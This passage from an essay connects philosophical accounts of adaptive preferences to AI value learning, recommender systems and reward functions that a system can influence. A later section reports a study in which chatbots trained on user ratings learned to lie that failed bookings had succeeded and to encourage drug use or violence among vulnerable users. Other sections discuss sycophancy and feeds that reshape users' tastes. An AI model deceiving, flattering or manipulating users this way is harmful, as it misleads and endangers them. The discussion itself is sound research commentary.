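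Some people, though, want an option removed. Some couples marry so that neither can leave on a whim, and a woman may oppose a new school because she fears her father-in-law will make her train for a job she doesn't want. Nussbaum's guarantees could overrule both wants. Nussbaum has a good reply to anyone who opposes the school, since other women may need it, but she has less to say to people who want to limit only themselves.

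Enoch relies instead on the difference between nonalienation and sovereignty. Even if the self-starving woman's preference is not fully hers, whether to eat is still her decision. He similarly thinks that disregarding a Mormon woman's choice to enter a polygamous marriage would seem to violate her sovereignty, even if injustice led her to consent. He doesn't settle how much weight sovereignty has against other values. Restraint also has practical reasons behind it, since outsiders find it hard to reconstruct what caused a preference and their interventions often only partly succeed. But he warns that restraint isn't always safer.

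Sovereignty protects the woman's power to decide, but not necessarily what other people gain from her decision. It can explain why officials shouldn't force her to eat, but it gives her husband no right to her share. A law that stopped him from withholding food would still leave her free to refuse it. Enoch makes the related point that we often have reason to help a friend with an unwise project because it is his own, but that this reason is weaker if he has the project only because others wronged him.

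### Khader's deliberative method

Aid workers need to know which wants to question and how to go about it. Khader (2009) argues that treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy doesn't help them much, because it picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor practical guidance. In her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines an *inappropriately adaptive preference* by three conditions:

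1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Basic flourishing is a modest standard that includes adequate food and health. The surgeon's dislike of luxury easily meets it, so her preference is not inappropriately adaptive even though she grew up poor. A man who grew up in comfort and then chose to fast until he was ill would satisfy the first condition but not the second.

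The third condition rests on a presumption that people generally want their own basic flourishing and tend to seek it when conditions allow. An aid worker who meets a woman resigned to hunger should assume that she would probably rather eat well. This gives the aid worker a reason to help that doesn't depend on regarding the woman as a poor judge of her own life. The presumption may be wrong about this woman, so the aid worker has to check it with her.

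Khader calls her approach *deliberative perfectionism*. It is perfectionist because it uses an idea of what is good for people, and deliberative because people from different cultures are supposed to work out that idea together. Aid workers then discuss with the people concerned whether a preference is inappropriately adaptive and what would help. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the aim as intervention that respects the agency of oppressed people and serves their own deep desires to flourish.

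*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a case that fits what Khader calls a forced tradeoff. A mother who can't feed her daughter wants the girl to marry, because she believes the girl will survive only with a financially stable husband. A visitor who assumed that the mother placed little value on girls might send someone to teach her about girls' rights. If he talked to her, he would learn that she wants her daughter to live and that the family needs food. Khader warns aid workers against the mistake of treating a lack of options as a psychological problem. They may also overlook what people gain from an apparently bad bargain, or mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation.

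*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that forced tradeoffs are not adaptive preferences, and reserves the term for certain psychological traits. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues for separating the different states that development writers call adaptive preferences, because the distinctions affect how to intervene. That seems right in the mother's case, since calling her preference adaptive could suggest that her mind needs changing. Because her preference concerns her daughter's marriage, she doesn't have the last word, even if she would about her own, so an aid worker should talk to the daughter too.

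Deciding what to do is harder when the money has already arrived. Khader describes a *self-subordination social recognition paradox* in microfinance, the practice of making small loans to poor people. Some women gain recognition from those around them by subordinating themselves. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptive preference nor Baber's account of rational choice under constraint explains an important version of the paradox.

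Suppose a borrower hands her earnings to her husband, and the neighbours admire her for it. Their respect is part of a good life, so she isn't simply choosing against her own flourishing. An aid worker following Khader's method would ask whether she would rather keep the money if people respected her for earning it. She may not know, but joining an association of women traders who admire one another's success could help her find out.

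The method is weaker when the organisation leading the discussion also provides the loans, because women may agree with whatever they think will keep the money coming. An aid worker could also treat every refusal as a reason to hold another meeting, so that nothing would ever count against the presumption. She could guard against both problems by promising that the loans don't depend on the discussion and by deciding beforehand what answer would persuade her to stop.

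### Would they go back?

Khader's third condition is a prediction about what people would come to think, and sometimes one can ask them later. Nussbaum reports that women who learn to read do not wish to undo it, and the women of Andhra Pradesh would not choose to return to their old way of life. Their answer looks decisive against the charge of paternalism, because they have lived in both situations and themselves say that the new one is better. They are glad of the programme even if it overruled their earlier preferences.

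Yet the victims of a successful manipulator wouldn't want to go back either. A sect that had thoroughly won over a recruit could report that he dreads returning to his former life. Everyone plugged into Zinke's preference adjustment machine would want to stay plugged in. The test depends only on whether people in the later condition prefer it to the earlier one, so anyone who can control their preferences in the later condition can make it pass, however bad it is.

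Nussbaum herself raises the worry that any political scheme might justify itself by pointing to desires it had created. She replies that human personality has a structure partly independent of culture. People want food, health, security and freedom of movement, and culture can blunt these desires but not eliminate them. She quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry.

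This is reassuring about food, but Nussbaum's own example shows how far culture can blunt a desire, since the women of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and apparently didn't think they were. She also admits that the lasting parts of human personality include aggression, so she doesn't treat a desire as good merely because it lasts. People's later approval therefore has only a supporting role in her argument.

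The test can also fail in the opposite direction. A man whose wife used to obey him may sincerely want the old arrangement back, but that doesn't show that her freedom was a mistake. At best, the test shows whether a change was good for the person who answers. Nussbaum concedes that she has mostly described what women came to want for themselves, and that men's willingness to live with equals is a separate question.

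One could try to repair the test by counting only the answers of people who have experienced both conditions. This excludes people who grew up in a sect and know nothing else. The test could then also count against an item on Nussbaum's own list, living in relationship with animals and nature. She observes that people used to nature can get used to living without it, and the reverse, and she is less confident about that item as a result. But the repaired test would still count the answer of a recruit who joined the sect at thirty, remembers his old life well, and now regards it as sinful.

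A second addition is the freedom to return. Endorsement is weak evidence when there is no way back, as with Holt, who can't undo becoming a parent. The women of Andhra Pradesh could stop washing so often or stop petitioning the government, so their continuing is better evidence than their praise for the programme. If the recruit would lose his home and friends by leaving the sect, we learn little from his staying. But a manipulator who has removed people's desire to leave can safely give them the freedom to do so. Some good changes, such as learning to read, can't be reversed, so the lack of a way back doesn't prove manipulation.

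Openness helps against influences that work only in secret. If the recruit learned that the sect had staged the miracle that converted him, he might leave. But someone can manipulate people openly. Marcuse described his proposal as censorship openly directed against the hidden censorship of the media. People living under it would know that somebody was choosing what they heard, but not what the excluded speakers would have said, so openness has to include access to critics.

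These additions are useful because they make it less likely that people would approve of a change that had harmed them. One can express this with Bayes' rule:

odds that the change helped, after approval = odds before × P(approve | helped) / P(approve | harmed).

Suppose 90% of people would approve of a change that had helped them, and 30% would approve of one that had harmed them. Approval then triples the odds that the change helped, so even odds become three to one. If a manipulator can get 95% of people to approve whether the change helped or harmed them, their approval doesn't change the odds.

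The government programme does well on this test. If it had taught the women a useless way to purify water, their children would have kept falling ill, and some of the women would probably have noticed. Members of a sect that promises rewards after death have no similar way to check whether the promise is true. The test is therefore most reliable for goods such as health, where people can check the results for themselves, and less reliable for changes in their ideals.

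Even a reliable version can be applied only after the change. Officials planning a programme in a new village can ask women in villages that have already had it, but those women can't consent on anyone else's behalf. Later approval also doesn't show that officials were entitled to use force. If they held the self-starving woman down and fed her, she might thank them a year later and be right that she was better off, but they would still have taken from her a decision that was hers to make.

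## Learning values from people who have had few options

An aid worker who follows Khader's method can ask a woman why she hands her earnings to her husband, but a program that learns people's values from their behaviour often has only a record of what they chose. If their options were poor, even an accurate record can be a bad guide to what they would want with better ones.

### Four women who choose alike

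Suppose that every Saturday a woman can either attend a free course (x) or work a paid overtime shift (y). A simple learner assumes that she doesn't always pick the option she values more, but becomes likelier to pick it as the gap between the two grows. If u(x) and u(y) are the values she places on the options, the *logistic choice rule* gives the probability that she takes the course:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

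She takes the course half the time if she values the two options equally, 73% of the time if she values the course one unit more, and 27% of the time if she values it one unit less. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version of this rule, *Boltzmann rationality*, as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning. The general version multiplies the values by a number, β, that represents how reliably people choose what they value. People choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best option when it is very high.

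The rule gives the same result for four women with very different histories:

| | Value of the course | Value of overtime | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | She has always felt this way |
| Maya | 0, formerly 2 | 1 | The college closed its courses to women like her for years and has only just reopened them |
| Carla | 2, minus a penalty of 2 | 1 | Her manager gives her worse weekday shifts if she takes the course |
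| Dana | 0 | 1, formerly −1 | Advertisements have made her want things that overtime pays for |

All four women take the course on about 27% of Saturdays, so the learner estimates that each of them values overtime one unit more than the course. Ten thousand such choices from each woman would narrow the estimate of 27% to within about half a percentage point, but the learner still couldn't tell the women apart.

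If Carla's manager leaves and the penalty ends, the course becomes worth one unit more to her than overtime, so from the next Saturday she takes it 73% of the time. The other three never faced the penalty, so their choices need not change. A learner fitted to the old records would still predict 27% for Carla. It would also have predicted no benefit from ending the penalty, because it attributes her past choices to a preference for overtime.

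Older records would help a little. Maya took the course 73% of the time before the college shut her out, and so did Dana before the advertisements. These records distinguish them from Ruth but not from each other, because the rule uses only the difference between the two values, which fell from 1 to −1 in both cases. Choices involving a third option whose value had stayed at 0, such as a day at home, would show that the course had lost value for Maya while overtime had gained value for Dana. But even these records wouldn't show why the values changed, since Maya might have the same record if she had learned from attending several courses that they were useless, which would be ordinary learning.

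In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that if someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, their preferences look the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. The philosopher Iason Gabriel applies the point to deprivation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he cites Sen on adaptation and warns that an AI system that responded only to people's preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

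### Values and decision procedures

So far the logistic rule has been taken for granted, but the learner has no proof that people choose in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such an assumption. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a *reward function*, R, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, p, which represents how the person turns those values into actions. A pair fits the observed behaviour, π, if

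p(R) = π.

An observer who could predict what a person would do in every situation still couldn't work out the person's values from behaviour alone. For any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning a reward function into behaviour) would produce the same behaviour. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

One might hope to rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that, in any reasonable programming language, several silly pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. On one of them, Ruth values nothing and acts by rote. On another, she values whatever she happens to do at each moment. A sensible account of her would have to include her actual biases and how strong they are,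 which probably makes it longer. (They argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

They also show that reversing both the values and the planner gives another pair that fits and is about as simple as the original. Under the logistic rule, for example, if β is 1 and Ruth values the course one unit less than overtime, she takes the course 27% of the time. The result is the same if β is −1 and she values the course one unit more than overtime, because she then tends to choose what she likes less.

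Observing people in more situations can resolve some ambiguities about their values, but it can't settle whether a choice reflects what someone values or a failure to choose well. When Carla moves to 73%, a stubborn observer could say that she has always hated the course and has started choosing badly in a new direction. To reject this, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. People routinely make such assumptions about one another.

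Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, a tired shopper may grab the wrong tin, but she doesn't search the shelves for the food she most dislikes. They think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it makes the reversed explanation of Ruth implausible. But it doesn't distinguish Ruth from Maya, since both choose sensibly given what they now value. To treat them differently, a designer needs a further assumption about which wants should count, and the philosophers' accounts differ on this.

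### Varying the options

Elster, Sen, Nussbaum, Enoch and Marcuse wrote about people and societies, not learning programs. The corrections that follow are inferences from their accounts, and these writers might not have endorsed them.

Elster's work suggests changing people's options and watching whether their preferences reverse. The college has just reopened its courses to Maya, so the learner could track her choices for a year. If she gradually returned to taking the course 73% of the time, that would be evidence that her lack of interest was an adaptation to the closure. If she stayed at 27%, she might have a settled dislike of courses, like the surgeon who still dislikes luxury after becoming rich.

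To use this test, the learner must describe the options in enough detail. Carla's behaviour changes when the penalty ends, but her preferences don't. She always preferred a course without worse shifts to overtime, and overtime to a course with worse shifts. A learner that recorded both kinds of course as "course" would wrongly count her as a case of adaptation, just as an observer would be wrong to think that Erna's taste for apples changes when an orange appears in the bowl.

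The main drawback of this test is that new options are expensive to provide, especially for the people whose wants most need testing. An app can easily show Maya another film, but it can't open a college to find out whether she would attend. It could ask her to imagine one, but her answer may reflect the low value she now places on courses. The test is also slow, and a year may not be long enough if she has lost confidence as well as interest.

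The test is also easy to abuse. A company could keep offering people something they had refused, then describe the first yes as the return of their real preference. It could also withdraw an option people liked to see how they would adapt. A fair test would add options without taking any away, fix the number of offers in advance, and count a continued refusal as evidence that the person means it.

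### A floor under learned preferences

Sen and Nussbaum's work suggests a limit on what the learner may do with people's preferences. Instead of correcting Maya's value for the course, a designer could require that everyone has access to certain basic goods, and let the learner satisfy preferences only within that limit. If ûᵢ is the satisfaction that the learner predicts for person i, the rule would be:

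maximise the sum of ûᵢ, provided that every person has at least one available way of living that meets every basic threshold.

The rule requires that a person have at least one way of living open to them that meets *all* the thresholds, because a woman who can either eat properly or go to school, but not both, does not have adequate opportunities. Like Nussbaum's guarantees, it leaves people free not to use their opportunities. No gain in predicted satisfaction can make up for pushing someone below a threshold. If the villagers' choices suggest that they value a new road three times as much as clean water, a planning system would still have to secure the water first.

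London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, developed a formal model along these lines, drawing on Sen and Nussbaum. It represents a person's freedom as the set of things they could do and be, given their resources, their own characteristics and the society they live in. For example, a two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but may not be for someone who is frail. They treat the basic minimum as a claim to be able to function above a threshold in each of several areas of life, and object to measuring every part of a life on a single scale of value. They developed the model to define what it means for an AI system to assist someone, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate it. Using it to limit what a learner does with deprived people's preferences would go beyond that purpose.

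The main advantage of a floor is that the learner can apply it without knowing which explanation fits each woman's choices. If education is on the list, the college must stay open to Maya, and Carla's manager must stop punishing her, whatever the two women's choices suggest. The floor also allows Ruth to keep working overtime.

But the learner would need information that choices don't provide, such as whether people are well nourished and can read. Somebody also has to choose the goods and thresholds. A poor country's government may be unable to meet every threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which shortfall to accept. Gabriel is fairly optimistic about the list, since he thinks most people accept that well-being has core elements, such as health, security and education. But he doesn't think AI should simply promote people's interests, because that leaves open how to settle conflicts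 between them and whose interests count.

The most likely abuse is turning an opportunity into a requirement. For example, an app might hide overtime shifts from Ruth until she enrolled in a course, on the grounds that education is a basic good. A government might also set the thresholds so low that it already met them, then cite people's learned preferences as a reason to provide nothing more.

### Discounting wants with unjust causes

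Enoch's account suggests giving a want less weight the more injustice toward the person helped produce it. Maya's low valuation of the course would count for less, assuming the college wronged her by shutting her out. Ruth's would count in full, and so would Carla's ranking, since the penalty has changed Carla's behaviour but not what she values.

To apply the discount, the learner would need a theory of justice and information about how each person's wants arose. A company that tried to collect this information would have to ask people about their childhoods, marriages and employers, and many would reasonably refuse to answer. The discount also doesn't specify what should replace the want. The learner could go back to the 2 that Maya once gave the course, keep the 0 she gives it now, or choose something in between. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) credits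 Elster with discussing whose perspective should count when preferences change, a question it treats as central for AI systems that can change people's wants.

A more serious problem is that the discount could silence the people it is meant to protect. Suppose half the people in a data set have suffered this kind of injustice, and the learner gives each of their choices a quarter of the usual weight. Their share of the total weight falls from 50% to 20%, and the learner's plans will mostly suit everyone else. A government could use the same method to ignore a minority's demands by arguing that a history of oppression had distorted them.

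Enoch's distinction between nonalienation and sovereignty suggests a safer version. The learner could keep a discounted want from benefiting those who caused it, while still respecting the person's own decisions. The college could not then use Maya's lack of interest as a reason to cancel courses for women. But if she told the app to stop mentioning courses, it would stop. This would prevent some of the worst uses of uncorrected values, though it wouldn't provide a complete set of corrected ones.

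### Distrusting satisfaction

Dana may give the scheduling app five stars because it finds her the shifts she wants. For Marcuse, if advertisers and employers have shaped her needs, her rating shows only that the app serves those needs well, not that it is good for her. His account implies that one should change the conditions that produce the ratings and then ask people to rate the app again. For Dana, this might mean fewer advertisements and a shorter working week on the same pay.

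Armstrong and Mindermann show why Dana's purchases can't settle the matter. They observe that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then naively conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. Dana's choices fit a reading on which she now values overtime at 1, but they fit equally well if she still values it at −1 and the advertisements have overridden her judgement.

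A researcher could learn more by removing the advertisements from some randomly chosen towns for a year, much as economists paid people to leave Facebook. If women like Dana went back to taking the course 73% of the time, the advertisements had been sustaining their desire for overtime. This still wouldn't show that the desire was false. Demand for vaccines might also fall if health campaigns stopped, but that wouldn't mean people don't need vaccines.

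Marcuse's approach leaves designers with little data they can trust until the working week is shortened, which few of them could bring about. It also gives them a dangerous excuse. If users hated a redesign, a firm could say that the old version had conditioned them and wait for them to change their minds. The users would have no way to show that the firm was wrong, because neither their praise nor their complaints would count. Marcuse rejected even a tribunal for judging needs, and he would presumably have rejected a computer program that judged them too.

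### Norms for an assistant

Tan and colleagues reject the idea that AI systems should simply match people's preferences. They cite Sen and Nussbaum on adaptation, and argue that better information can't solve the problem when an oppressive or addictive environment has changed someone's preferences. The new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so designing a system to look for informed preferences gives it no basis for favouring either.

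They propose instead that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A good general-purpose assistant would admit that it may be wrong about what a person wants, and would leave hard choices to the person. It would look for the values behind someone's requests and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also refuse to harm other people.

This would help Carla. When she asked for overtime, a good assistant might find out that she would prefer the course and help her complain about the manager. It is less clear what the assistant should do for Maya. It seems right to mention once that the courses have reopened, but the ideal doesn't settle whether to encourage her old interest or accept its loss. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

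They also point out that developers who train chatbots on human feedback already use norms of this kind. Raters who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not which kind of life they would like for themselves. Deprivation can therefore affect a chatbot through its raters' idea of help as well as its users' choices. If raters assume that women like Maya have no use for education, they may give the highest score to an answer that just finds her another shift.

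Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. For judgements about harm, they suggest developers might choose raters from the people most directly affected, partly because those people tend to know most about the harm. Carla knows more about the penalty than an outsider does. But before the government programme, the women of Andhra Pradesh lived with dirty water every day and apparently didn't consider it unhealthy. Sen's account of bargaining within families suggests a similar problem with negotiation, since people who attach little value to their own well-being tend to get worse deals.

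When actual negotiation fails, Tan and colleagues would accept norms that people *would* agree to, and they discuss what might make such an agreement fair. A designer would then have to judge what Maya would ask for if she had never learned to expect so little, which her choices don't reveal.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to negotiated norms for a different reason, which is that parties with bad values may agree on norms that endorse those values. Kazeev and Phan would make accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constraints on every AI system, whatever its users prefer. As with the floor of basic goods, the system may not trade these constraints away, but they govern its conduct rather than what people have. The constraints would forbid an assistant to tell Maya that the college was still closed, but wouldn't require anyone to open it.

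### Recording the reasons behind a choice

Edelman and colleagues argue that a list of preferences leaves out too much because it omits people's reasons. Like Nussbaum, they think that correcting preferences for bias or poor information relies on values that the preferences don't supply. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record what people care about, why, and how their values fit together.

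One method uses a chatbot to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice, and keeps only the considerations they value as more than a means to something else. Someone who begins with a religious rule might end up saying that the girl should be able to talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge which values are wiser to follow in each situation. In a study of a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

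Interviews like these could distinguish some of the four women from one another. Ruth might say that she enjoys the company at work, and Carla would probably mention her manager. But Enoch's self-starving woman could sincerely say that giving her food to her husband is part of being a good wife, and the interviewer might record this as one of her values. The second stage might not correct it, because neighbours who followed the same custom could judge her wise. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Americans' approval of the method doesn't show how well it works for people who have learned to want very little.

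### Recommending under uncertainty

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, products and videos that people see online, already use learned preferences on a vast scale. Researchers usually justify these systems by saying that they estimate what people prefer and so recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Such an account would have to explain cases like that of the four women. A system could predict all their Saturdays equally well, but that would not be a good reason to think that overtime was equally good for all of them.

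*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that when a recommender is uncertain whether a suggestion would benefit someone, it should hold back or make a cautious suggestion that is less likely to leave them worse off. This would be sensible for Dana, since a system that stopped promoting extra shifts would at least not add to the pressure on her. It would help Carla much less, because even if the app recommended nothing, she would still have to choose between an overtime shift and a course that her manager will punish her for taking.

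## Learning values when wants are manipulated or already trained

So far, advertisers have changed what Dana wants and the scheduling app has only recorded the result. But suppose the app also chooses which advertisements she sees. It could then get a five-star rating by finding her the shifts she wants or by changing her preferences to fit the shifts available. It could do this every day with millions of people, and its designers might not notice which method was producing the high ratings.

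### Values that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* provides a model of this situation. In the standard model of sequential decisions, a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The paper adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change both the outside world, s, and the person:

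(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁).

Every cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by the values someone holds in January and bad by the values they hold in March. The designer has to decide which values count. Two obvious candidates are the person's original values and the values they hold at each moment:

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

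Suppose Leila uses a video app for ten weeks. A varied feed is worth 1 to her each week. A narrow feed, full of celebrity quarrels, is worth 0.5 in each of the first two weeks, but after that she has come to value it at 3 a week. The varied feed totals 10 over the ten weeks. The narrow feed totals 5 by her original values, which makes it worse, but 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 3 = 25 by the values she holds at each moment, which makes it better.

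The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over n weeks, where n is at least 2, the narrow feed has a real-time reward of 3n − 5 and the varied feed has n. So a system that plans two weeks ahead would keep the varied feed, while one that plans three weeks ahead would change Leila's taste. The paper proves this more generally for people with two possible sets of values. If changing their values would raise the average reward in the long run, a system that maximises real-time reward will change them once it plans far enough ahead.

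Making systems short-sighted is not a reliable solution. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so a system that ignores later effects will tend to promote it. YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid this.

The paper compares eight standards. To apply them to Leila, we assume that without the app she would see the varied feed and keep her original values, and that she would still value the varied feed at 1 after her taste changed.

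| Standard | How it judges the ten weeks | Result for Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values she holds each week | Narrow, 25 to 10 |
| Final reward | By the values she ends up with | Narrow, 30 to 10 |
| Initial reward | By her original values | Varied, 10 to 5 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values she would have had without the app | Varied, 10 to 5 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the values she holds each week, provided the app doesn't alter how they develop | Varied, because the narrow feed alters them |
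| Myopic reward | One week at a time, by her values that week | Varied, 1 to 0.5 in the first week |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values she could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Varied, because her original values rate the narrow feed lower |

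Five of the standards keep the varied feed, but they can also reject a change that looks desirable. Suppose Leila is choosing between listening to familiar songs and taking violin lessons, which are dull for two weeks until she discovers that she loves to play. With the same numbers, the same five standards reject the lessons. As the paper points out, a different story about the same mathematics can make an influence look desirable, so the feed example alone may not be a good reason to adopt one of these standards.

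Relying on original values can also do harm. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories and wants to see more of them, this standard gives the system a reason to keep him believing them, even if he starts to have doubts. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even if he was unhappy.

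The paper concludes that all eight standards either risk rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or forbid so much that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. A better standard may still exist. People also manage to help friends whose values are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

### Which values each account would use

Elster would want to know how Leila's taste changed. If someone designed the app to change it, he would condemn the manipulation, which suggests going back to her original values. If nobody intended the change, she may still have adapted, because the narrow feed removed other videos from her options. One could restore the varied feed and see whether her old taste returned. But Elster gives original values no special authority, since they may be adaptive too. A girl whose school stopped teaching music might value violin lessons at only 0.5 because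 she had given up on them.

Enoch would discount Leila's new taste if the app wronged her and that wrong helped produce the taste. Lying to her about the videos would presumably wrong her, but it is less clear that openly recommending them would. We can't use his criterion to choose between the two scores until someone has worked out what a company owes its users.

Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether she could still sleep, see her friends and make her own plans, rather than treat either set of values as final. This is closest to the privileged standard, although a list of capabilities sets minimum thresholds and doesn't score everything in a person's life. If both feeds leave her above every threshold, the list gives no reason to prefer either.

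Marcuse would distrust both sets of values, because the society that made the app also formed the tastes she had before she used it. He would want the answer she would give if she were free. The model can supply that answer only if she could actually reach a cognitive state in which she would give it, and even then nobody would know which state that was.

Pettigrew's work on attention best explains why the violin lessons seem different. Leila learns what is good about playing by playing. But a feed can work this way too, since someone who watches two weeks of bird videos may find out that birds are interesting. A designer would need to know what happened during those two weeks, which a rise from 0.5 to 3 doesn't show.

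### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot on users' ratings can teach it to manipulate those users. They started with a small chatbot that had already received safety training. Other AI models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

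In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if users wanted encouragement. It did so even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got similar results without telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

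The researchers' remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in safety examples improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

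Most of these results concern deceiving people or indulging wants they already had. The setting closest to Leila's case involved simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Williams and colleagues made users who went ahead enjoy the experience and tend to give higher ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. They call this setting unrealistic, and they mostly trained the chatbot to look only one or two steps ahead. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but they don't show how large that minority is among real people.

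### What people want from a chatbot

*Sycophancy* in a chatbot means telling users what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal situation briefly with three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The chatbots had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

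Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people, if anything, disliked extra sycophancy. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten decisions, drawn from a set of thirty that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot. Some chatbots had an added instruction to make people feel confident in their leanings. Participants rated these chatbots 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the others on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same one again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant.

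The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one whose validating language they had removed. People may like some validation without wanting more than ordinary chatbots provide. The subject probably matters too, since someone who wants to be right when forecasting share prices may want understanding after quarrelling with her sister.

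The ordinary chatbot improved some decisions even though it was sycophantic. It brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them apart. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on this gap. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so a ban on all influence would have prevented some useful advice. But participants were making single decisions, so we can't tell whether the conversations changed anything they valued.

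There is less evidence of lasting change. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. People generally prefer to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

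Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge one another. If so, the chatbot has changed what people want from their friends. But the difference in where participants wanted to go for advice appeared early and persisted, as it also would if they simply liked one chatbot better. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. A stronger test would afterward give everyone the neutral chatbot for a few months. If the groups still differed, the earlier conversations would have had a lasting effect.

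Recommender systems may have larger effects because people use them for years. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making people more satisfied. But this could happen without any change in taste, since people can only click on what they see.

### Setting limits on influence

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes in people's preferences from manipulation. They argue that designers should consider two further kinds of preference. *Meta-preferences* are the desires about desires that Frankfurt's test uses. *Preference-change preferences* are about how one's preferences change, such as a wish not to have one's tastes changed by hidden messages. Franklin and colleagues use Colburn's argument about covert influence to rule out manipulation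 and induced addiction.

Asking people about the process could help Leila. She might welcome an app that introduced her to new music but object to one that made her enjoy quarrels. The model of changing values has no direct way to record such an objection, because its reward functions judge what the system does and not the change from one set of values to another. A designer could add a penalty, c, for changing her taste without permission. Over n weeks, the penalty would deter a system that maximises real-time reward only if

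c ≥ 2n − 5.

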